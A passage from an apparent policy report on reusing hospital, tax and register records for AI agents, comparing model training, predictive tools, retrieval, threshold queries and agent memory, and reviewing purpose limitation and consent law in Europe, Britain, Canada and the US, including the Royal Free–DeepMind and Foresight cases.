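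A single blood test predicted diabetes better than the model did. UK Biobank's volunteers are also richer, better educated and more often white than the British population. Some of what the model learned was about record-keeping. Doctors diagnose septicaemia mostly in hospitals, and the model predicted it at eight times the usual rate for people with any other hospital record. That may partly be because people who go to hospital are sicker, but it also reflects whose hospital records the study had.

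### Larger models and plain-text lives

Researchers have since applied next-event prediction to far more patients. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, which the American medical-records company Epic Systems built with Microsoft from 115 billion medical events. *TWICE* (2026) mentions another model that uses Delphi-2M's design and was trained on data from 1.7 million patients of an American hospital group. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) describes HealthFormer, which used data from far fewer people but included 667 measurements, covering sleep and gut bacteria among other things.

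Other teams rewrite records as ordinary sentences so that they can use a language model already trained on words like "nurse" and "divorce". Stark, Sopasakis and colleagues (2025), in *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility*, replaced each code with its written label. A row of numbers became a statement that a man of 34 lives in Halmstad, is married and has no children. This helps when codes change over the years, because their labels often stay similar. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, did something similar with a long-running German survey.

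| Model | Data | Task | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | De-identified records of 118 million US patients | 78 medical predictions | Mostly matched or beat models built for one task | Did worse on outcomes for patients with high blood fats |
| HealthFormer | Over 15,000 research volunteers | Future health measurements and disease | Improved 27 of 30 predictions of disease and death | Needs measurements that few governments hold |
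| LifeSentence | About 65,000 survey members | Next life event and the age at which it happens | Event right 61.6% of the time; event and age right 35.3% | Uses answers people chose to give, not administrative data |
| Swedish text models | Registers covering 6.9 million people | Who will move to another municipality | Best balanced accuracy 0.739, where 0.5 is chance | A simple regression scored 0.732 |

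Only the Swedish models in this table learned from government registers, and there the advanced methods added almost nothing.

Conversational agents run on language models, so plain-text records matter for them. Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) wrote software, described in *The Book of Life approach*, that turns Dutch registry entries into biographies of about three pages. They produced more than 100 million biographies, in various formats, for four million people. Their example follows Johan, who lives with Mary and their child Anne, moves out, and later marries Josephine and has a child, Rick. The software can add details of each household member, so a text about Johan may describe four other people who never dealt with the agent. A developer could train a model on such biographies, or give the agent Johan's biography when he asks for help.

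England has tried training a language model on national health records. The project, Foresight, used Meta's Llama 2 model (Ball, 2025, *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*). The model and the de-identified data stayed inside NHS England's secure data environment (NIHR Maudsley BRC, 2025), a trusted research environment where approved users analyse data without taking it away. NHS England paused the project in June 2025, after a joint committee of two doctors' bodies said nobody had told it that the training data included family doctors' data collected for COVID-19 research (Digital Health, 2025, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*). NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still describes the project as paused.

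### What training leaves behind

After training, the developers can delete their copy of the records and keep only the model's weights, but anyone who can query the model might in principle extract traces of individual records. A secure environment reduces this risk by restricting who can use the model. A public agent has to answer questions from millions of people, so it would lose much of that protection.

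Correcting errors is also difficult. If the hospital fixes a wrong diagnosis in the register, the model's weights stay the same, and removing one person's influence from a trained model is much harder than deleting a row. The life2vec project was partly exempt from the European right to be forgotten because its purpose was research. Shmatko and colleagues suggest training on artificial histories instead of real ones. A version of Delphi-2M that learned only from such histories scored 0.74, nearly as high as the original. But the original model generated those histories, so this approach still requires training a model on real records first.

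This route helps the mother only a little. A model that had learned from many families' records might mention physiotherapy sooner, because children like her son often receive it, but it would have no information about her son in particular. It would also have learned what families received, which can differ from what the law entitled them to. If most eligible families had never heard of the home-adaptation grant, the model would learn that families like hers do not get it. The published rules would be a better source on entitlements.

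### Why good predictions do not make a helpful agent

A Dutch competition gives the clearest evidence of how well administrative data can predict one person's life. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, asked researchers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used registers covering the whole population and could learn from about four million people. They could see income, education, jobs, housing and family ties going back to the 1990s, but not medical treatment.

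The best entry used decision trees and scored 0.59 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births the model predicted. A model in the style of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model each scored 0.57. Of the people the winning model predicted would have a child, 55% did.

A separate contest trained models on survey answers from only 987 people, and its winner scored 0.76. The two scores are not directly comparable because births were more common in the survey group, which makes a high score easier. But when the organisers tested both winning models on the same people, the survey model made smaller errors. Its main advantage was a survey question about whether people intended to have children. A simple model using only the answer to that question scored 0.64.

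More data would probably not have closed the gap. The register model improved little with data on more than 100,000 people. Some of the error was also due to chance, since two couples who both want a baby may conceive years apart. Sivak and colleagues estimated that chance in conception and pregnancy alone would keep even an ideal model somewhat below a perfect score. Medical records might have reduced the error, but not the part due to chance.

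This is encouraging for conversational agents, though not for training them on registers. If the mother hopes to return to full-time work, an agent can find that out by asking her, even though twenty years of payslips may suggest the opposite. LifeSentence reproduced the tendency of German women to move into part-time work after having a child. That is a fair description of the past, but an agent that relied on it might show the mother only part-time jobs.

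A forecast also doesn't show whether her son qualifies for the allowance, which depends on his diagnosis and the law, not on the probability that similar children receive it. It doesn't show what would help, either. Shmatko and colleagues warn against reading Delphi-2M's patterns as causes that someone could act on to change a person's health. If children who see a specialist early tend to do worse, this may be because doctors refer the most seriously ill children first.

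### Calling a separate predictive model

Developers can let an agent get forecasts from a separate model instead of building forecasting into the agent's own model. Shmatko and colleagues suggest that a health-care language model could call a model like Delphi-2M when it needs a forecast, just as chatbots already run web searches. The agent would send the patient's age, sex and past diagnoses, receive a set of risks, and explain them in ordinary language.

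Rystrøm and colleagues point out that outside companies usually train the large language models that public bodies use, so a public body cannot fully inspect or control them. Under this arrangement, it can still control the small predictive model. One of their examples, a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses a simple statistical formula learned from past child-welfare records, and auditors can see how much weight each factor carries. The tool doesn't include a conversational agent, but it shows that a score can be open to inspection even if the agent that reports it is not.

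Each time the agent calls the tool, it must send some of the person's details, which the tool's operator can see and may log. The score the tool returns is new personal information, and the agent's operator can see it too. If an input was wrong, staff can correct it and run the tool again, but the old score may remain in a transcript or another office's file. The tool's weights raise the same problems as those of any other trained model, except that fewer people can query the tool directly.

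The mother might benefit from a tool that estimated whether her son will need a wheelchair within three years, because she could plan the changes to her home. An agent that checked her abuse-risk score before answering would not help her. The right tool for the question she asked is a benefits calculator, which applies rules that officials have written and is not trained on anyone's records. Such calculators can also be wrong. Rystrøm and colleagues cite legal research showing that failures in American benefits software typically came from rules that programmers had coded incorrectly.

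### Looking up the person's own record

In retrieval, the agent first checks who the mother is and whether it may see her file. It then requests the file from the data custodian, which returns all or part of it. The software adds this text and her question to the model's input, and the model writes a reply. The model's weights don't change. Once the conversation ends, the operator can discard the text, unless it has been saved in a log, a transcript or the agent's memory.

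According to Rystrøm and colleagues, Estonia is upgrading its government chatbot, Bürokratt, in a way that would let a language model query the country's public-sector data systems. They describe the project as an early vision of an agent, so it offers no evidence yet about how well retrieving personal records works.

A system in the Mexican state of Tlaxcala shows what careful retrieval involves, although it looks up official procedures and never personal files. *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (Cruz Degante, 2026), written by the system's designer, covers 380 real queries over eight weeks. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for this method.) The system runs on the state's own server, so people's questions do not go to a commercial cloud provider. It answered 89% of queries from fixed templates. When a language model did write the reply,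 a separate program checked that every fee in it also appeared in the official record. Auditors found no invented fees in 40 such replies, but with so small a sample, the true rate could still be almost 9%.

When a person's question is unclear, the Tlaxcala assistant offers a menu of options, and about 53% of the people who saw one left without choosing. Asking people questions is useful, but they may leave without answering. If the mother's agent could confirm her son's diagnosis from the hospital's record, it would not need to ask her about it.

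Retrieval also makes correction simpler, because if the hospital amends the diagnosis, the next lookup returns the amended version. The mother still has to know the entry is wrong and persuade the hospital to change it. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company's systems process her family's file each time the agent reads it.

### Asking for a yes or a no

The agent often needs much less than the record. Manuel Kilian, who heads the Global Government Technology Centre in Berlin, gives the example of housing support. In GovInsider's *Agentic state vision requires an ecosystem-wide approach to data innovation and stewardship*, Kilian says an agent checking whether a family qualifies only needs to know if its income is above or below the limit. This is a threshold query. For the home-adaptation grant, with an invented limit of 40,000 a year, it would work like this:

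| | Full record | Threshold query |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for | The household's income record for 2025 | Whether the household's 2025 income was 40,000 or less |
| The tax authority returns | Both parents' employers, monthly pay and benefits | "Yes" |
| A leak could reveal | Where the parents work, what each earns and when one of them lost a job | That the household's income was at or below 40,000 |

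The tax authority does the comparison on its own computers, so the agent never receives the income figure but still gets everything the grant's rules require.

The tax authority also has to control which limits the agent may ask about. If the agent could choose any limit, it could narrow down a family's income by asking about 50,000, then 25,000 or 75,000, and continuing to halve the range. Ten questions would narrow an income between 0 and 100,000 to a band about 100 wide. The authority should therefore answer only for limits that appear in a benefit's rules. Even a proper request gives the tax authority information about the family. If only one grant uses a limit of 40,000, the authority can guess that the family has applied for it, and perhaps that a child is disabled.

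A bare "no" can also hide an out-of-date record. Suppose the tax authority answers from a return from before the mother lost her job. She or the agent might notice the old salary in the full record, but with a threshold query neither can tell why the answer was no. Kilian wants government data to carry information about its origin, such as whether a hospital has verified a birth. The tax authority's reply could similarly include the tax year and the date of the last update, so that the agent can ask whether anything has changed since. The mother should also be able to see the figure the answer was based on, even if the agent cannot.

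### Storing what the person says

Agent memory starts with the conversation. The mother might mention that her son has begun to use a walking frame, that she sleeps four hours a night and that she is waiting to hear about the grant. The agent could save these details as notes for later conversations. A month later, it could ask about the grant without her having to explain everything again, which neither a trained model nor a benefits calculator could do.

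Designers choose how much an agent remembers. The Tlaxcala assistant remembers little more than the procedure under discussion, which lets someone who has asked about a permit type "cost" and get the right fee. A relational agent needs to remember more, and for longer. Its operator can usually read what it stores, including the note about her sleep, and other officials may be able to read it too unless the law prohibits it.

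The mother can easily correct the notes if she can see them, and she should check them from time to time. If her son has an operation and no longer needs the frame, the old note could lead the agent to suggest the wrong equipment. Deleting one copy of a fact may leave others, as with ChatGPT.

Memory can also undo the benefits of retrieval. If the agent looks up the boy's diagnosis and saves it as a note, a correction by the hospital will reach the original record but not the note. If the operator later trains a model on stored conversations, the diagnosis could end up in the weights. A promise not to train on government records therefore needs to cover what the agent has read and written down, as well as the original files.

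### Comparing the routes

The table rates each route for the mother's question.

| Route | Usefulness | Exposure of data | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on many people's records | Low: general patterns, nothing about her son | High: many people's records may leave traces in a model that the public uses | Poor: correcting a record does not change the weights |
| Calling a predictive model | Some use for planning, little for deciding entitlement | Medium: the tool receives family details and creates a new score | Mixed: staff can rerun a score but not easily remove people from the tool's training |
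| Retrieving the full record | High | Medium to high: the agent sees the family's file, perhaps including relatives | Good, if nobody keeps extra copies |
| Threshold query (a limited form of retrieval) | High where a rule sets a clear limit | Low: one yes or no | Good, if the answer carries a date and she can challenge it |
| Agent memory | High over months, low in a first conversation | Medium to high: it depends on what she says and who can read it | Good in principle, but copies may remain |

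An agent could answer her well without training on anyone's records. It could read the published rules, ask the hospital to confirm that her son's diagnosis qualifies, and ask the tax authority whether the family's income is below the limit. With her permission, it could then remember that she had applied. Training is easier to justify for questions that rules can't answer, such as which seven-year-olds with cerebral palsy will need surgery before they are ten. A hospital could use a separate model in a secure environment to predict this and pass the result to the boy's doctor.

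## When the law allows records to be reused

The rule of purpose limitation lets an organisation use personal data only for the purpose it collected them for, or for one that the law treats as compatible. This is the main legal limit on putting hospital, school and tax records into AI agents, since officials collected hardly any of those records for use by agents. The rule allows some reuse, but it is much less restrictive about looking up one family's file than about training a model on everyone's files.

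### A test in five steps

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, contains a detailed version of the rule. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. A data custodian considering a new use has to work through five steps:

1. Identify the purpose of collection. Article 5 requires a specific and explicit purpose, so "improving services" is too vague.
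2. Decide whether the new use is compatible. Article 6(4) lists five factors: the link between the two purposes, the setting in which the custodian collected the data, how sensitive they are, what the new use could do to the person, and the safeguards. The custodian can skip this weighing if the person consents or a suitable law authorises the use. Research and statistics count as compatible if the custodian follows Article 89.
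3. Find a legal basis. Without consent, a public body usually relies on a task in the public interest that some law has given it, and the task must need the data.
4. Check for sensitive data. Article 9 bans the use of data about health, ethnicity, religion and several other matters unless an exception applies. There are exceptions for medical care, social protection, substantial public interest and research, and most of them depend on further legislation.
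5. Apply safeguards. The custodian must use no more data than it needs and keep them secure. For research, Article 89 also requires data that identify nobody, if such data would be enough.

A use may be compatible with the original purpose and still be unlawful because no law gives the public body the task, as the British Parliament spelled out in 2025. Whether a use is lawful can also change as an agent handles a record. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) distinguish seven states of information, including retrieved, inferred, remembered and acted upon, and argue that each raises its own questions about legal basis and retention.

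### Looking up one family's file

A mother whose seven-year-old son has cerebral palsy might ask a public agent run by the council that pays home-adaptation grants what help the family can get. The council would need the hospital to confirm the boy's diagnosis and the tax authority to confirm that the family's income is below the limit.

The hospital recorded the diagnosis to treat him, and the tax authority recorded the income to collect tax, so using either record to pay a grant is a new purpose. Most of the five factors favour this reuse. The mother asked for help, she would expect the council to check her claim, and the likely result is money for a ramp. The diagnosis is sensitive, but a yes-or-no answer reveals little else.

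The legal basis may be harder to establish. The law under which the council pays the grants may not let it obtain evidence from a hospital. If it doesn't, the agent can't fetch the diagnosis without another legal basis. The exception for social protection in Article 9 also depends on what national law provides.

Even the income query may involve sensitive data, because the grant's limit can suggest to the tax authority that a child is disabled. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact counts as sensitive.

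The same lookup can fail if its purpose changes. If the agent saved the diagnosis in its memory in case it proved useful, the council would fail the first step, because possible future usefulness is not a specific purpose. Few families who had never contacted the agent would expect it to search their files to see whether they were missing out on grants. The council's legal position would be stronger if a law authorised such searches.

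Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 lets listed public bodies share data for particular objectives, such as helping households that struggle to heat their homes. This makes the permission public and specific, but ministers can extend it by adding bodies and objectives through regulations. A House of Lords committee considered a new set of regulations on 2 September 2026, according to Hansard's *Digital Government (Disclosure of Information) Regulations 2026* (2026).

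### Training on everyone's files

Suppose the council wants to train the agent's model on the hospital and tax records of a million families. None of the families asked for anything. The link between treating a child in 2014 and building a chatbot in 2026 is weak, the data include diagnoses, and the model's weights may keep traces of them. If treated as product development, the project would probably fail the second step.

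Developers therefore have a strong reason to call such a project research, because the GDPR treats research as compatible with the purpose for which the records were originally collected. The GDPR interprets research broadly and includes privately funded work. The label fits a research prototype such as life2vec better than a project meant to deliver a working public service.

Using the model to advise the mother is not research, even if building it is. Under British law, researchers cannot rely on the research provisions if they process data to make decisions about particular people in the dataset, except in approved medical research. A council that turned a research model into a service would need a new legal basis.

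The third step is also difficult, because the data must be necessary for the task. An agent can answer the mother without being trained on anyone's records, so the council would have a better case for using them to train a model that predicts which children will need surgery.

Purpose limitation may block valuable uses that nobody could have foreseen when the data was collected. Researchers often can't ask a million people for permission, and some of those people will have died. These are good reasons for a research exception, which the GDPR has, but weaker reasons for letting an agency build a product first and decide later what it is for.

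### Canada's separate rules

In Canada, the rules on reuse depend on who holds the record. The Privacy Act, in force since 1983, covers federal departments. Section 7 lets a department use personal information without consent for the purpose for which it was obtained, or for a use consistent with that purpose. Section 8 applies the same standard to disclosure, with exceptions. For example, a department may disclose information if another federal law authorises it, or if the public interest clearly outweighs the invasion of privacy.

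In *Bernard v. Canada* (2014), a case about passing employees' home contact details to their union, the Supreme Court held that a consistent use must be connected directly enough to the original purpose that the person would reasonably expect it. A parent who claims an income-tested federal benefit would expect the department to check her income, so retrieving her income record can meet this standard. But the Income Tax Act has its own secrecy rule, and the retrieval would also have to fit one of its exceptions.

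Training an AI model on old claims fits the standard less well, because someone who filled in a claim form in 2009 would hardly have expected it to be used that way. A department could argue, though, that the model would help it run the same program.

The research exception in section 8 is fairly loose. The head of the department must be satisfied that the research needs identifiable information, and must get a written promise that the researcher will not disclose the information further in identifiable form. The section doesn't require an ethics review or exclude companies. The Act leaves much to the department's judgement, so a department could be stricter.

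The Act is weak in other ways. It has no rules for de-identified data, and the Privacy Commissioner can recommend that a department stop misusing records but cannot order it to. The government promised in "AI for All" to continue its review of the Act, with attention to transparency, privacy and international standards (ISED), but it set no deadline for new legislation.

The Statistics Act is much stricter. Under section 17, only people who have sworn an oath of secrecy may examine identifiable returns, and they may not disclose information that can be linked to an identifiable person. Academic researchers who use confidential files must become "deemed employees" of Statistics Canada and take the oath. The agency can collect tax and hospital records from other bodies for statistics, but it cannot pass a person's details back to a benefits office or tell the mother's agent what she earns.

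This rule is also an obstacle for Anindya Sen's plan to let firms train models on Statistics Canada's data. If someone could extract a person's details from a model's weights, releasing the weights could breach section 17. The agency would have to show that the weights did not reveal anyone's details, or Parliament would have to change the law.

Provinces have their own laws for health records. Under Ontario's Personal Health Information Protection Act, a hospital can usually rely on implied consent when it shares a record with others who are treating the patient. It generally needs express consent to give the boy's diagnosis to a benefits office, and his mother could give that consent for him. Researchers need a plan approved by an ethics board. A hospital may also use its own records to improve the quality of its care. This permission could plausibly cover building a model that helps its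 surgeons, but probably not letting a vendor keep the model to sell elsewhere.

Under Québec's law on health and social services information, which took effect in July 2024, researchers can get identifiable information without consent, but only after a privacy assessment. They must show that the work needs the information in that form, that asking for consent would be unreasonable, and that the project's value outweighs its effect on privacy. This test requires much closer scrutiny of whether the project is worth the intrusion than the federal research exception does.

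### What Bill C-36 would change

Bill C-36, which the federal government introduced on 15 June 2026, would replace the privacy part of PIPEDA, Canada's private-sector privacy law. According to Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), it would cover certain employee information and personal information that organisations handle in the course of commercial activities. Because the bill is aimed at businesses, it would not settle whether a ministry may train a model on its own files.

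Bill C-36 would matter for companies that supply agents. If a firm ran an agent for a department, the department would remain responsible under the Privacy Act for the records the firm handled. But private-sector law could apply if the firm used the conversations to improve its own products. The promised AI agents for students could also come under the bill if a company offered them commercially.

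Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) describes the bill as still based on consent and as the third attempt at reform in six years. The bill is narrower than its predecessor, Bill C-27, which included an AI law and died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025 (DLA Piper, 2026). C-36 has no equivalent AI provisions. It would also move oversight of private-sector privacy from the current Privacy Commissioner to a new regulator, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. An agent that combined government files with a company's own data could then come under two regulators.

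The Parliament of Canada still listed Bill C-36 at second reading in the House of Commons in late August 2026. *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September that the autumn session would decide what happens to it. The penalties could reach $25 million or 5% of global revenue. But *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (Parliament Audit, 2026) cites law professor Michael Geist's estimate that the law would not take effect until about 2030. By then, companies could have run student agents for several years under the old rules.

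### New rules for research in Europe and Britain

The European Health Data Space Regulation, which came into force in March 2025, has unusually direct rules on AI training. It creates a common system for reusing health data across the EU, in which public bodies issue permits for approved purposes. The two columns below are separate lists.

| Permitted purposes include | Banned purposes include |
|---|---|
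| Health research, including product development | Decisions that harm the people in the data |
| Training and testing AI systems as part of such research | Worse terms for jobs, insurance or credit |
| Improving care by drawing on other patients' records | Advertising and marketing |
| Health policy and official statistics, for public bodies | Developing harmful or addictive products |

Most of the rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029. For some data, including genetic data, they apply from March 2031.

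Under these rules, a company could apply to train a model that predicts which children with cerebral palsy will need surgery, but an insurer could not use the same data to raise a family's premium. The ban on addictive products could also matter for relational agents, because a regulator might have to decide when a companion that encourages daily use is a product designed to create addiction.

Users must work in a secure environment and can take out only non-personal data. A company that wanted to put its trained model into a public agent would therefore have to show that the model contained no personal data.

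Britain has changed its law in a different way. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether or not it is commercial. The GDPR already supported a broad definition, but only in its non-binding explanatory notes. The act also lists purposes that count as compatible without any weighing of factors, including responding to emergencies, protecting vulnerable people and detecting crime. Its main data protection changes took effect in February 2026.

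A company training a model on British records can now point to a clearer definition of research, but it still has to meet the other requirements, including the limit on decisions about particular people. The shortcut for reusing records to detect crime may matter more for agents. It might make it easier for a benefits agency to justify giving fraud investigators some of the information it collected to help a claimant.

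### The United States

In the United States, several statutes govern the same records. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from disclosing a person's record without written consent, with some exceptions. One allows disclosure for a "routine use" that is compatible with the purpose for which the record was collected. An agency can create a routine use by publishing a notice, so it has a large say in what it may disclose.

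HIPAA, the US federal health-privacy law, covers most hospitals, doctors and insurers. They can use records for treatment, payment and their own operations without the patient's specific permission, and for research if a review board waives the need for it. Properly de-identified records fall outside the law, so a company that obtains them can use them to train a commercial model. Similarly de-identified records may still count as personal data under the GDPR.

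FERPA covers schools that receive federal education money. A school can share records with a contractor that does work the school's staff would otherwise do, provided the school controls how the contractor uses them. An AI tutor could look up a pupil's record under this rule. The contractor would need a different justification to use the record to build a product for other customers.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

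The duty of confidence that doctors owe their patients gives English health records a second layer of protection. Doctors can normally assume that a patient agrees to have their records shared within the team treating them. Other uses need explicit consent, special legal approval or a strong public interest. In the Royal Free case, a hospital trust relied on assumed consent for a purpose other than treatment.

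In September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust agreed to give patient records to DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought the year before. DeepMind was developing Streams, a phone app to alert doctors and nurses when a blood test suggested acute kidney injury, a sudden and sometimes fatal loss of kidney function. The trust supplied identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, including several years of past data. Most people learned of the arrangement only when *New Scientist* published the agreement in April 2016.

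The trust argued that it was providing direct care and could rely on implied consent. Streams supported care once staff began using it, but the records were first used to test the app. Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, an official adviser on patient confidentiality, concluded that this testing was not direct care. A patient who had gone to the emergency department with a broken wrist would have had little reason to expect a technology company to use the record to test a kidney app.

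In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office found that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998. The trust had not told patients enough, and the regulator was not persuaded that testing the Streams app required 1.6 million records. The finding was against the trust because it was legally responsible for the data. The regulator did not fine the trust, which agreed to correct the failings and was able to keep using Streams.

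Andrew Prismall, a former patient, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of the whole group for misuse of private information. The High Court dismissed the claim in May 2023 and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024, but neither court ruled that the transfer had been lawful. Because Prismall had not brought evidence about each patient, the claim could rely only on facts common to all of them. The judges held that those facts did not show that every patient had a realistic claim. Someone whose record showed a brief visit for a minor complaint, for example, might not have one.

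Streams applied a standard NHS formula to blood results and did not use AI, so the breach did not involve training a model. The same problem could arise with an agent that only retrieves records, if its developers tested it on real files before launch. They could avoid much of the risk by testing first on invented patients and then on the files of a few volunteers.

The case also shows that a regulator's finding may do little for the people affected. The trust broke the law, but 1.6 million patients had no practical way to claim compensation together. A public body can't assume that the courts will remedy the harm if its agent misuses a whole population's records.

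### Foresight

The Foresight case was about the limits of a permission for research. The first version of the model, described in *Foresight* (2022), was fairly small. It learned from hospital records, including doctors' written notes, and five clinicians tested it with simulated patients. Researchers tried it at two London NHS trusts, King's College Hospital and South London and Maudsley (NIHR Maudsley BRC).

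The national version of Foresight drew on about 8 billion events from 57 million people, according to *UK AI 2025* (2025), a set of slides by one of its researchers. According to the same slides, the data were available only for research related to COVID-19, and industry partners could not see the data or the model. The data and the model also stayed in NHS England's secure environment, so Foresight's data were much better protected than the records the Royal Free gave to DeepMind.

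The dispute was about family doctors' records, which NHS England began collecting in 2020 to respond to the pandemic. The campaign group medConfidential set out the history in a complaint to the regulator, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). A research consortium obtained the records for a project on heart disease and COVID-19, and an advisory group of doctors discussed that project in 2020 and 2021. Foresight started in 2023 under the same agreement. The campaign group found no sign in the published minutes that the advisory group had ever considered Foresight, and suggested that the consortium had approved it through its own process.

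A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners then wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful (Patient Safety Learning, *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*). Family doctors had a direct stake in the answer because each practice is the legal controller of its patients' records under current British law (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*) and is accountable for how it shares them.

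The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office. NHS England defended its "strict governance and controls" but agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. It also closed the approval route that Foresight had used. According to medConfidential's account of the minutes, NHS England's own advisory group declined to support most of the other projects it examined that were waiting in that route. This suggests the problem went beyond one AI model.

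A narrower limit in the terms on which NHS England had collected the data would still apply even if Foresight's developers argued that the GDPR treats research as compatible with the original purpose. NHS England described the aim as predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic". That could include almost any illness in England since 2020, so it would hardly limit how the data could be used.

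General-purpose models are hard to reconcile with purpose limitation because their value comes from being useful for tasks that their developers have not yet chosen. A custodian knows roughly what it is approving when it approves a study of heart attacks after COVID-19, but much less when it approves a model that can forecast any diagnosis and that someone may later adapt for planning, treatment or an agent.

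The project is still paused, and little more about it has become public. In September 2025 the ICO released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model, according to its *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). The research team released a preprint in 2026, but medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that it contains no results, because the team had not asked for any to be checked and released before the pause. The group also reports that nobody has submitted the project for approval and that the investigation report does not seem to be public.

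medConfidential campaigns against much of this kind of data use, and its complaint is not a legal ruling. Without the investigation report, outsiders cannot tell whether Foresight broke the law. Without results, they cannot tell whether the model was any good either, although two government ministers praised it at its launch in May 2025.

### When a trained model is personal data

Purpose limitation applies only to personal data. If a trained model counts as personal data, its owner needs a legal basis to keep, share or use it, and the people in the training data may have rights over it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it, but still applies to the records used in training and to any personal data users later enter.

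European regulators have disagreed about whether AI models contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, because their weights hold fragments and statistical relationships rather than records. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case.

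Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant. One is that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model. The other is that users could obtain such data through their questions, intentionally or not. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. The developer should keep records of how it chose the training data, limited what the model could memorise and tested the model against attacks.

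The answer can also depend on who can query the model. A test that was adequate inside a secure environment would not be enough if a government put the same model into an agent open to the public.

The board also considered unlawfully trained models. A regulator can order a developer to correct the problem and, in serious cases, to delete the training data or the model. An organisation that obtains a model from another developer should check appropriately how it was built. But if the model is anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to its later use, even if the training broke the law. People could then be unable to object to a model trained unlawfully on their public-sector records.

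In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice added to the uncertainty in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about comments that a banking authority had passed to a consultancy under code numbers instead of names. The court held that such data are not necessarily personal for every recipient. Their status depends partly on whether the recipient could realistically identify the people. A company that received only a model's weights might argue on this basis that it held only anonymous data, even if the hospital that held the original records could identify patients.

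The European Commission proposed going further in November 2025. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would write a version of this approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. It would also confirm that developers can rely on "legitimate interests" to train and run AI systems, and would allow some sensitive data to remain in a model despite efforts to remove them. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the new definition, arguing that it would narrow people's protection.

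The proposal on legitimate interests would help companies more than governments. The GDPR does not let public authorities rely on legitimate interests when carrying out their official tasks, so a health ministry would still need a basis in law for training the model.

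## Consent and opting out

Even where the law lets a government reuse records without consent, officials often give people some say, because a lawful project can still collapse when the public hears about it. Projects in England and Canada have collapsed this way. AI agents make people's choices harder to respect. Someone who changes their mind can stop an agent from looking up their file again, but their records are hard to remove from a model already trained on them.

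### Ways of asking permission

Under specific consent, a person agrees to one stated use of their data. For example, a public-sector AI agent might ask a mother for permission to confirm her son's diagnosis with the hospital for a home-adaptation grant. She knows who will learn what, and why, so she can make an informed decision.

Specific consent works badly for AI training. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) argues that people can agree to the training but cannot foresee what a general-purpose model will later produce or who will use it. A government would also have to reach millions of people, some of whom have moved abroad or died. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) reports that even well-intentioned developers struggle to get informed consent on that scale. The study draws on interviews with 12 people who build AI, supply its data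 or campaign about it.

Broad consent covers a whole field, such as health research, and lets a committee or data custodian decide which projects fit. UK Biobank's volunteers gave this kind of consent when they joined. Without it, developing the disease-prediction model Delphi-2M would have required new permission from about 400,000 people. Broad consent lets people support research that nobody has designed yet, but they have to trust whoever decides what counts as research. For example, someone who volunteered to help cure diabetes may not have intended their data to be used to build a commercial chatbot.

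Another approach, called dynamic consent, is to ask people again whenever a new use for their data comes up. This keeps permission up to date, and a relational agent could do it easily because it already talks to the person. But people tire of being asked. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a three-day meeting of 30 experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) give the example of cookie banners, which have trained people to click without thinking. People might also agree to a request from an agent they have grown fond of when they would refuse the same request on a form.

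An opt-out system includes everyone who does not object. It keeps most of the records while letting people with strong objections leave, but it is fair only to people who know about it. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* describes a May 2026 survey of 1,279 people in which 36% did not know they could opt out of sharing health data, and another 21% were unsure.

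Finally, a government can use records without asking anyone and rely on public oversight to prevent abuse. The best argument for this is that everybody benefits from a well-run health service, so everybody should contribute data to it. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Cohort 3* (2025) reports on a public consultation commissioned by NHS England and the health department, in which 106 people completed 18 hours of discussion. About a quarter of them concluded there was a strong case for allowing no opt-out, because free care involves a "social contract".

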